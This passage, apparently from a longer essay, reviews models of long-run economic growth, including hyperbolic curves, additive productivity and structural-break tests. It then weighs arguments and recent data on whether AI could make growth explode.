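The curve's growth rate is below the actual rate for a century and a half and then above it. By 2019 its rate is above 6%, nearly twice the actual rate of the previous two decades. With B at 0.55 and growth at the actual rate of 3.7%, the formula gives a date of about 2069 instead of 2047.

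Roodman found the same errors with the full model. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, and all four observations since 1990 were low. He concluded that the nineteenth century had probably broken with the past. The model also fails badly when it is fitted to income per head, where its typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BC.

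The AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth* argues for a curve without using an equation, by listing how long world output took to double. Starting from AD 1, the doublings took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, and the most recent one took more than 20. Christiano sees a gradual acceleration, with fast and slow stretches, and expects it to resume. Each doubling was usually no more than twice as fast as the one before, and the largest speed-up was threefold, in the two centuries before 1765. But doublings stopped getting shorter in about 1975. A reader of the post replied that growth was around 6% in 1965 and around 3.5% three doublings later, and that growth had previously always been faster after three doublings.

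### Why the feedback stopped

The smooth curve depends on extra output leading to extra people, as it usually did until the nineteenth century. Then, as countries became richer, families became smaller, a change called the demographic transition. One explanation is that new technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

World fertility fell from about 5 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Davidson argues in a report for Open Philanthropy that because of the fall in fertility, higher output no longer led to more workers. Technology and capital could still increase each other, but this feedback was too weak on its own to keep growth accelerating.

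The timing fits quite well. Families in the leading economies began to shrink in the late nineteenth century, and American income per head has grown at a steady rate since then. World population growth kept rising until the 1960s, and world output growth stopped rising soon afterwards.

The transition explains why growth stopped accelerating better than it explains why American growth stayed constant. Roodman pointed out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If growth in ideas depended only on population growth, growth in income per head should have fallen too. Charles Jones's answer, described earlier, is that schooling and research kept expanding and made up the difference, which they cannot do forever. Roodman thinks the steady growth of the last two centuries may be a temporary exception to the long acceleration. That is possible, but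 the mechanism behind the accelerating curve has stopped working, so the curve is a poor basis for predicting the date of any future acceleration.

### A straight line with breaks

Nearly every model of growth assumes that productivity rises by a percentage each year. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argued that it rises by a constant amount. The two assumptions are:

exponential: A(t + n) = A(t) × (1 + g)^n

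additive: A(t + n) = A(t) + b × n

Here A is total factor productivity (TFP). If American TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That was growth of 2.45% in 1947 but only about 1.2% by 1988, when TFP had doubled. On this view, the American productivity slowdown is the decline in percentage growth that results when TFP rises by a constant amount each year.

Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to TFP data for 1947–83 and extended both to 2019. The line stayed close to actual TFP, while the exponential went far above it. He then made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries between 1890 and 2019, using only the data available at the time of each forecast. The line did better in every country, and the exponential's typical error was 30–60% larger. The line also did better for Taiwan, even though TFP there rose more than fivefold from 1955.

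With capital's share at 0.3, output per hour grows about 1.43 times as fast as TFP, because higher productivity also leads firms to invest in more equipment. The line implies that American output per hour grew about 3.5% a year in the late 1940s and 1.3% by 2019. Actual growth was close to this, at 3.3% in 1948–73 and about 1.3% in the decade after 2004. The line misses the computer boom in between, when growth reached 2.8%.

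A single straight line cannot describe several centuries of productivity, because extending it back a little before its starting date would put productivity at zero. Philippon therefore allowed rare breaks at which the slope b changes, and found them in Britain around 1650 and 1830 and in the United States around 1933. The British figures are derived from GDP per head, because no TFP data exist for those centuries, and do not adjust for changes in working hours.

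| Break | Yearly rise before | Yearly rise after | Ratio | Growth rate just before | Growth rate just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, about 1650 | 0 | 0.0014 | undefined | 0% | 0.35% |
| Britain, about 1830 | 0.0014 | 0.0058 | 4.1 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| United States, about 1933 | 0.017 | 0.057 | 3.4 | 1.0% | 3.3% |

(TFP in 1890 is set to 1 in each country.)

These breaks are the best evidence for three-to-fivefold jumps in any of the long-run models. Both ratios that can be calculated fall within that range, and Philippon connects the American break with electricity and engines. But growth then slows. By 2019 the straight line gives American TFP growth of less than 0.9% a year, which is lower than just before the break. The growth rate did jump, but only temporarily, so these were not step changes.

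Steps and straight lines also imply different long-run gains from a technology. Philippon imagined that the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. TFP today would be 58% higher if growth is exponential, because the head start compounds, and about 10% higher if growth is additive.

Marginal Revolution's *Additive Growth* (2022) called Philippon's paper very interesting but objected that the line fits TFP better than GDP, and the claim about jumps is about GDP. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, pointed out that output has grown faster than exponentially over the very long run, and that no obvious technology accompanies the break in 1650. Philippon's results also depend on what counts as TFP. His line includes the gains from a better educated workforce. Without them, the amount added to American TFP each decade has shrunk slightly, though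 the decline is not statistically clear.

The newest work supports the line mainly for the modern United States. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) gave each theory a starting probability and updated it according to how well the theory forecast TFP ten years ahead. Even when they started with strong odds on the exponential, the probability of the line had risen to nearly 100% by 2022, though the data up to 1960 could not distinguish the two theories. In a later version, they claim strong evidence only for the United States and describe other countries' figures as consistent with the line.

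Jones and colleagues also give a rule for how long it takes to tell a line from an exponential. The gap between them after t years is roughly:

gap = e^(gt) − 1 − gt

Exponential and additive growth that start at the same level and rate look alike at first. If the gap between them must be twice the measurement error to tell them apart, that takes about ten years with growth of 2% a year and errors of 1%. With growth of 0.1% a year and errors of 20%, an optimistic error figure for the Middle Ages, it takes nearly 800 years. No series is good enough to show whether growth before about 1800 was additive or exponential.

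### Garfinkel's critique of the curve

The researcher Ben Garfinkel made the main case against the smooth curve, and a long exchange with Roodman and others followed. He accepted that growth is far faster now than in the distant past, but doubted that it had risen smoothly with the size of the economy. He thought a few separate changes could explain the historical record equally well.

Garfinkel fitted an equation like Kremer's to world population up to 1700 and got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. Zero, which means plain exponential growth, is well inside that range. If the evidence for a curve comes mainly from the last three centuries, it shows only that growth rose after 1700, which was already known. He also thought the early data were too poor to support any equation.

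The rest of Garfinkel's argument is historical. He found it plausible that each way of life had its own limits on growth. Foragers could not accumulate much property, farmers depended on plants for nearly all their energy, and neither had organised research. He also suspected that part of the rise after 1500 came from a single event, the arrival of maize and potatoes from the Americas, which would look like part of a trend if fitted with a smooth curve.

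Roodman replied that Garfinkel was wrong to test for an exponent of exactly 1, because any exponent above zero produces accelerating growth. Roodman's own estimate was 0.55, which is close to the top of Garfinkel's range, so the data before 1700 cannot rule out either Roodman's curve or steady exponential growth.

Roodman's other objection was that Garfinkel offered no full statistical model. Any shape can fit any data if there are no limits on the errors. A proper test has to state how the errors behave, for instance that they are independent, and then check whether they do, as Kremer had done. Roodman agreed that growth may well have come in episodes, and said that his own model's errors suggested this, but he knew of no simple theory that would produce episodes. He also noted that growth in steps can still reach infinity if each mode is faster than the last.

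Christiano, who took part in the exchange, argued that growth must have sped up before 1700. Output grew by about 0.075% a year from AD 1 to 1700. If it had grown at that rate for the previous 10,000 years, world output in 10,000 BC would have been about $57 million in Maddison's dollars, enough to keep 140,000 people at subsistence. The usual population estimate is four million, which is hard to believe is nearly thirty times too high.

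This shows that growth sped up at some point after 10,000 BC, which Hanson's steps also imply. A better test is whether it sped up during the farming era. The population atlas by McEvedy and Jones, which both Kremer and Roodman used, gives about 5 million people in 5000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 610 million in 1700. Growth was therefore almost constant, at 0.07% a year before AD 1 and 0.075% after, close to Hanson's 0.076% for farming. A smooth curve with Roodman's exponent that passes through the first two figures would reach infinity before AD 900. Doubling the earliest figure, or halving the one for AD 1, would only delay that until about 1330. Roodman's model can still fit these figures because it includes random shocks that can hold the economy back for centuries.

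The farming era looks more like a step than a curve in these numbers. But the early figures are guesses, and filling gaps by assuming steady growth would produce the same pattern. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with steady acceleration, and suggests that perfect data might show some periods of acceleration and some distinct modes, which seems about right.

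### What a break test can detect

A structural-break test looks like a neutral way to settle the matter. The version Philippon used, by the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, tries every possible year as a break. For each one it calculates the average growth before and after, and adds up the squared differences between actual growth and those averages. The year with the smallest total is the best candidate. The test then asks whether the change is too large to be chance:

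test value = (average after − average before) / (s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s is the typical yearly swing in growth, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of years on each side. For a date chosen in advance, a value of about 2 is convincing. If the test picks the best of many dates, some will look good by luck, so the value has to be about 3.

In eighteenth-century Britain, annual growth of income per head had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. With 100 years of data on each side of a break, the standard error of the difference in average growth is 0.5 points, so the average would have to change by about 1.5 points for the test to detect it. British growth per head rose by only about one point after 1830. Tests that use the level of output can detect somewhat smaller changes, because a recovery usually follows a bad harvest. The American break that Philippon dates to 1933 passes easily,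 but its date could be anywhere between the late 1920s and the Second World War.

There are no yearly figures for world output before 1900. If someone joins the estimates for 1700 and 1820 with a smooth line and runs the test on the result, the data will show 120 years of identical growth. Yearly variation then appears to be almost zero, so any difference in growth between this period and the next looks overwhelmingly significant. The test will find a break at 1820 whether growth rose that year, rose slowly over a century, or did not rise and Maddison's estimate for 1820 was wrong.

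Interpolation can also hide real breaks. Interpolating between figures for 1000 and 1500 turns the medieval boom, the Black Death and the recovery into five centuries of steady growth. Roodman refused to use the HYDE population database because its interpolated figures would have looked like extra evidence.

His own series has the same problem on a smaller scale. For dates before 1500 with no income estimate, he assumed that income per head rose and fell with population. World income per head in his series therefore drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the survivors of the Black Death in Europe became richer. Hanson's series relies on DeLong's income estimates, which DeLong calculated from population growth. Any equation fitted to these series is partly fitted to the assumptions used to fill their gaps.

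Too many data points can mislead as much as too few. When Roodman used his million-year series of world output with a figure for every year after 1950, the median projected date for output to become infinite was 2060. With one figure per decade over the same period, it was 2041.

Philippon mainly advises judging a model by its forecasts instead of by how well it fits the past. An exponential and a quadratic curve fit 130 years of American GDP per head about equally well, although the exponential is off by about $8,000, or 13%, at the end. Hanson's blend and Roodman's curve both forecast world growth above 5% for 2000–19, which was too high. The straight line did much better, but its forecasts were for productivity in a few dozen countries, not for world output.

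### How many jumps make a pattern?

Even if everyone agreed that growth came in steps, the two jumps in Hanson's blend would be too few to establish a rule about their size. If jump ratios follow a lognormal distribution, as many quantities that multiply do, the usual 95% range for the typical jump, based on ratios of about 250 and 150, runs from 9 to about 4,000. The range for the next jump is wider, from no jump at all to nearly 40,000-fold.

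Philippon's two ratios, 4.1 and 3.4, are much closer together, and both agree with Wood's rule. But the same calculation still gives a typical jump by a factor of between 1 and 14. Two similar numbers can easily come up by chance, and these come from Britain and the United States, a century apart.

Adding more jumps would help only if they were comparable. Hanson's ratios compare the growth of world output under different ways of life, Philippon's compare productivity in one country just before and just after a break, and ARK's compare averages over periods it chose. People also tend to count periods when growth rose as technological revolutions and leave out inventions such as the printing press, which spread across Europe without a visible jump in output. A list compiled this way would show large jumps even if most new technologies had no effect on the growth rate.

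## What does the record say about growth under AI?

There have been too few jumps in growth to establish a rule about their size, but many people draw the weaker conclusion that, because growth has sped up before and almost nobody saw it coming, nobody should be sure it won't speed up again. Mint's *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?*, a reprint of The Economist's 2025 article, gives the Silicon Valley version of this argument, which is that growth of 20–30% a year sounds preposterous, but for most of history so did the idea that the economy would grow at all.

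### The argument from precedent

Davidson set out the argument most carefully in a 2021 report on whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Income per head in frontier economies has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests that growth won't change dramatically. But the growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within decades.

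Davidson gave both trends some weight. He relied more on the steady 2% for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more on the long acceleration for the distant future. He argued that someone who doesn't know why growth rose in the past shouldn't rule out another rise on the basis of 120 years of steady growth.

This argument gives no definite probability, because the result depends on whether we count in years or in doublings of world output, and the record doesn't show which to use. On Davidson's figures, the growth rate has risen tenfold twice in about 12,000 years. If such rises are equally likely in any year, the chance of another before 2100 is roughly 1%. But world output has doubled only about 16 times over that period, or about eight times per tenfold rise. At 3% growth it would double about three more times by 2100, so if tenfold rises are equally likely in each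 doubling, the chance is roughly one in three.

Economists have mostly expected the steady trend to continue. In the survey Davidson used, experts expected world income per head to grow by 2.1% a year on average until 2100, and each thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. Davidson noted that they saw only twentieth-century growth rates and that nobody asked them about AI or unlikely outcomes. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI.

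### Clancy's test of the British precedent

In *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (2026), the economist Matt Clancy examined the case that people cite most, the Industrial Revolution. British GDP per head grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, roughly 15 times as fast. The argument is that if this could happen once, a tenfold acceleration today is not absurd.

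The ratio of 15 depends on the periods chosen, as do the other ratios for Britain. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022) puts growth per head at 0.13% a year for 1086–1700 and 0.48% for 1700–1870, a ratio of 3.7. Clancy's earlier period ends before the growth of the later seventeenth century, and his later one leaves out the slow start of industrialisation.

Clancy accepted the figure of 15 and asked how strange the new growth rate would have looked to people at the time. Ten times the old average was 0.7% a year, and single years with growth that fast were fairly common when the Industrial Revolution began. In Broadberry and Wallis's figures for 1700–50, the typical yearly swing was about 3.5 percentage points. If growth varied around the old average of 0.07% with swings of that size, it would exceed 0.7% in about 43 years out of every 100. People in 1700 had often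 seen such years, but they had not seen a century in which bad years failed to cancel them out.

Ten times today's average growth rate would be about 20% a year. Clancy found that growth at ten times the world's long-run average is much rarer now, and usually happens in countries that have just found oil or are rebuilding after a war. If growth in a rich country swings by about two points around an average of 2%, a year of 20% is above that average by nine times the typical swing. There are therefore better grounds for doubting forecasts of 20% than there were for doubting 1% in 1700.

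Clancy then measured the British acceleration against yearly volatility, using the standard deviation. In outline, the calculation is:

growth after the jump = growth today + (past rise / past volatility) × volatility today

The past rise in growth was 1.02 − 0.07 = 0.95 percentage points, or 0.27 standard deviations given past volatility of 3.5 points. With today's growth at 2% and volatility at two points, the formula gives 2 + 0.27 × 2, or about 2.5%. Clancy's own estimate for frontier economies is about 2.8%. At that rate, income would double in 25 years instead of 35, but growth would still be far below 20%.

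The result depends largely on the choice of measure. Rich economies are less volatile now than Britain was before industrialisation, so the formula cannot project a rise above the original 0.95 percentage points. Clancy's method is close to adding the past rise to today's growth rate. The table applies the British precedent to 2% growth in four ways.

| Measure of the British acceleration | Size | Growth per head after a similar one today |
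|---|---|---|
| Ratio, Clancy's periods | about 15 | about 29% |
| Ratio, Broadberry's periods | 3.7 | about 7% |
| Percentage points, Clancy's periods | 0.95 | about 3% |
| Standard deviations, Clancy's estimate | – | about 2.8% |

Choosing between these rows requires a reason to think that new technology multiplies the growth rate, adds to it, or moves it in proportion to volatility. The last seems the least likely. Before 1700, yearly swings came from harvests, epidemics, wars and errors in the records, none of which limits how fast technology can improve. Better records could also shrink the measured medieval swings, and the same acceleration in the Industrial Revolution would then count as more standard deviations.

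Post-war Japan shows that a country's past volatility does not always limit its later growth. Japan's growth per head rose by about four percentage points after 1944. For that rise to be only 0.27 standard deviations, the standard deviation of its pre-war growth would have had to be about 15 points. Japan was catching up with richer economies, so its growth is weak evidence of how fast the frontier can move.

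Clancy's analysis is a good answer to the claim that people who doubt 20% growth are repeating a mistake from the 1700s, but it cannot set an upper limit on growth under AI.

### A different argument: AI as labour

Davidson's report also makes an argument that doesn't rely on extending past trends. It argues that AI could replace workers, including researchers, and works out what would follow. People often treat this argument and the one from past trends as the same, but either could be wrong without the other being wrong. AI could replace labour even if growth had never jumped before, and even a perfect record of jumps wouldn't show whether AI can do the work.

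Davidson starts from the feedback between people and ideas, which broke down when richer families began to have fewer children. If AI systems could do the work of people, that feedback could resume, with ideas raising output, output funding more AI systems, and those systems producing more ideas.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked through the mathematics. They defined explosive growth as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries from a crash. Their model has two parts:

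output = A × K^β

growth of A ∝ A^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

A is the level of technology, K is everything that investment can increase, and β measures how much output rises when K does. The exponent φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how well extra research spending works. Growth keeps accelerating if λ/φ + β is above 1.

To illustrate the condition, suppose research spending doubles, which eventually multiplies A by 2^(λ/φ). Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how fast ideas get harder to find, which imply that λ/φ is about 0.32. Today investment can buy machines but not workers, so β is about 0.3. Doubling both machines and research then multiplies output by 2^0.62, or 1.5. That is not enough to double both again, so growth from this source fades. If machines could also do the work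 of people, β would be close to 1, and doubling everything would multiply output by 2^1.32, or 2.5, so each round would produce more than enough for the next doubling.

Discover's *AI will drive explosive growth in the global economy* notes that electricity, cheap air travel and computing were revolutionary, yet other factors always limited the growth they made possible. One of the nine counterarguments Erdil and Besiroglu consider is that earlier technological revolutions failed to speed up growth, and they tentatively judge most of the nine unlikely to be decisive. Their model gives a reason to expect AI to be different. An electric motor made each worker more productive, but nobody could build more workers, so β stayed low. But if AI turns out to be another tool that people use, the record of motors and computers is the right guide.

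Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, argued that people rely too heavily on the example of electrification, which brought large gains after a delay. He gave equal weight to the post-war productivity boom, which was not driven by a radical new technology, and to the computer boom, which faded early.

### What would an AI worker cost?

Erdil and Besiroglu also showed that growth could be explosive without any new ideas, if AI workers were cheap enough. In this second model, people invest part of their income in AI workers and the rest in ordinary equipment. The growth rate is proportional to the share of income saved, and it falls as an AI worker costs more. For growth of 30% a year:

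cost of an AI worker ≤ (saving rate)^(10/7) × $150,000

With a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. On one best guess, a human brain performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the actual cost by dividing that number by the 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a dollar bought on the hardware of the time. The result was also $15,000, so the condition was just met.

But $15,000 is the price of a year's work, and the formula needs the price of adding a worker to the stock. They assumed that a chip runs for three years, so that price is about $45,000. Growth in the model is proportional to cost^(−0.7), so the higher price lowers it from 30% to about 14%. They also assumed that equipment hardly wears out, and acknowledged that dropping this assumption would require more precise estimates. Replacing a third of the chips every year, along with a few per cent of other equipment,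 would cancel the 14% growth.

If an AI worker cost $4,500, the same calculation would instead give growth above 40% a year, even after replacing worn-out chips. Hardware has become cheaper since 2023, and the estimate for the brain could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. The conclusion depends on the cost of an AI worker, and the history of growth since 1500 has no bearing on that cost.

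Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because the models have to be applied to conditions in which economists have never seen them work.

### Land then, labour now

History can still help the mechanism argument by showing what happened when an economy stopped depending on something scarce. *Explosive growth from substitution* treats the Industrial Revolution as a move away from dependence on land, and asks whether AI could bring a similar move away from labour. In the extreme case, where AI does everything, GDP per head could grow without a fixed limit. The essay finds the evidence lacking so far, because labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, and points out that labour has far more varied uses than farmland had.

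Labour's share matters because of a simple result from the standard growth model:

long-run growth of output per head = TFP growth / labour's share of income

If TFP grows by 1% a year and labour earns 60% of income, output per head grows by about 1.7% a year. The smaller labour's share, the more output rises when firms respond to higher TFP by adding equipment. If TFP growth stayed at 1%, labour's share would have to fall to about 17% for output per head to grow by 6% a year, which is roughly what ARK Invest's forecast requires.

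The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), citing the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), reports that labour's share of output in American business outside farming was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. That is the lowest since the series began in 1947, but still far above 17%. In the English model described earlier, land's weight took about a century to fall from 0.54 to 0.29.

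### Weak links

Charles Jones and several co-authors have developed the main reply to the mechanism argument, which is that the slowest tasks limit the whole. They compare production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose a house takes 1,000 hours of work and AI does half of them instantly. Builders still need the other 500 hours, so they can put up twice as many houses but no more, however good the AI becomes. In general, if people need every task in fixed proportions and workers can move to the tasks that remain:

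output multiple = 1 / (1 − s + s/m)

Here, s is the share of the work that AI speeds up and m is how many times faster it makes that work. The formula leaves out any shortage of machines or electricity.

The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) makes a cruder version of this argument. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling their productivity would raise output by only 20%. The weak-links formula gives 11%, because people who get twice as much legal advice do not also get twice as much care or housing. Spread over ten years, this one-time gain would add a little over one percentage point a year to growth, more than computing contributed in the early 1990s.

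Growth can be very fast despite weak links if AI can do nearly everything. The next table shows how much annual growth would increase during the transition if AI took over a share of all work and did it instantly and at no cost.

| Share of work AI takes over | Output multiple | Added growth if it takes 10 years | Added growth if it takes 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.3% | 0.4% |
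| 50% | 2 | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 10 | 26% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 100 | 58% | 9.6% |

The 5% row is close to an assumption made by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise world output by no more than 1–2% in total over a decade. As Mint points out, his estimate assumes that AI can do only about 5% of tasks more cheaply than people, and it relies partly on research from 2023, when AI was much less capable. The 5% looks too low now. For annual growth to be four percentage points higher for ten years, AI would have to take over about a third of all work in the world.

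Erdil and Besiroglu accept that bottlenecks exist but argue that they usually leave room for a large one-off rise in output, and that growth is explosive during that rise if automation happens quickly. The table supports their arithmetic, but automating 90% of work in ten years may not be feasible, since much of it is physical and someone has to build the robots.

Weak links limit research too. AI that instantly proves theorems or writes code speeds up a drug programme only until the programme has to wait for clinical trials. This may be why people can be excited about AI and still cautious about growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening, citing OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids move.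 They still consider growth above 10% in the next 10–15 years extremely unlikely, and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies.

Another question is what people would want to buy. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) objects that nearly all economic studies of AI examine how much more the economy could produce, and few address what the extra productivity would be for.

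### The forecasts side by side

Forecasts for the next decade or so differ by a factor of more than 20:

| Source | Economy | Forecast or scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | World | 1–2% more output in total over ten years |
| Moll and Imas | Advanced economies | 4–5% a year as a baseline |
| ARK Invest | World | a little over 7% a year by 2030 |
| Anthropic's three scenarios | United States | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year |
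| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | United States | 10–15% a year |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness* | Not specified | 30% a year and beyond |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | Not specified | output doubling, perhaps yearly, in the 2030s |

Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* explains that Anthropic's scenarios are not predictions, and that their results depend on assumptions about what AI can do and how fast firms adopt it. In the middle scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, and output is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work and repeatedly improves itself, and output is 32.4% higher.

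If the 32.4% gain builds up over five years on top of ordinary growth of 2%, growth averages about 8% a year, so the 15.4% must be a rate reached near the end of the period. That rate could be the start of lasting faster growth or the steepest part of a one-time rise in the level of output. The scenario stops in 2030, too early to tell which.

### Growth so far

Measured growth has barely moved. MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026), a Russian financial news report, gives American GDP growth of 2.1% for 2025 and a Federal Reserve forecast of 2.3% for 2026. The IMF estimates that the world economy grew a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025. ARK's 7% would exceed world growth in 2021, when the economy was rebounding from the pandemic.

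The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the latest quarter, July to September, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter. The annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Over the three months, the economy grew by 1.1%.

Single quarters are a poor guide to the trend. Growth was 4.4% in the third quarter of 2025 and fell to 0.7% in the next, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). The 2026 figure has already been revised once, from 3.4% to 4.3%. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the change largely to new data on software prices. If statisticians lower their estimate of how much software prices rose, the same spending counts as more output. As AI changes what software costs,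 more of measured growth may depend on these price estimates.

Output per hour is a better indicator of AI's effects because it excludes growth that comes from people working more. It rose 2.1% in the nonfarm business sector over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in that quarter, and that it has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

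That is a jump ratio of about 1.5, close to the one that computers brought in the 1990s. Output per hour is now almost 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. It is hard to attribute much of this to AI, because the faster period began three years before chatbots reached the public and includes the upheaval of the pandemic. If AI had recently become the main cause, growth over the past year should be noticeably higher than the average since 2019, but it is slightly lower.

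### How long to wait

Growth has been slow while AI has progressed quickly, as the history of earlier technologies would suggest. Steam took about a century to reach its greatest effect, electric motors about 40 years and computers about 20. If AI takes as long as computers did, counting from the first widely used chatbots in late 2022, the gains would arrive in the early 2040s. If the delay halves again, they would arrive in the early 2030s. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but ARK's forecast of 7% growth by 2030 requires AI to take effect faster than any of these technologies did, and across the whole world.

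AI could still add to growth at an earlier stage than steam did. By the growth-accounting formula given earlier, AI equipment that earned 1% of income and grew by 50% a year would add half a percentage point to annual growth, whereas extra steam engines added 0.004 points before 1800.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses output growth and other data to look for signs of an AI growth explosion. It compares each new figure with a distribution of possible values. A figure below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against an explosion, one between the 80th and 95th percentiles as mild evidence for it, and anything higher as strong evidence for it.

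The larger the change in growth, the sooner such evidence could appear. Suppose American growth per head has averaged 2% over the past 75 years, with yearly swings of two points. The break test described earlier would detect a lasting rise to 7% within about two years. A rise to 4% would take about four years to detect if the starting date were known in advance, and about ten if the test had to search for it. A rise to Clancy's 2.8% would take nearly 40 years to detect, even with a known date.
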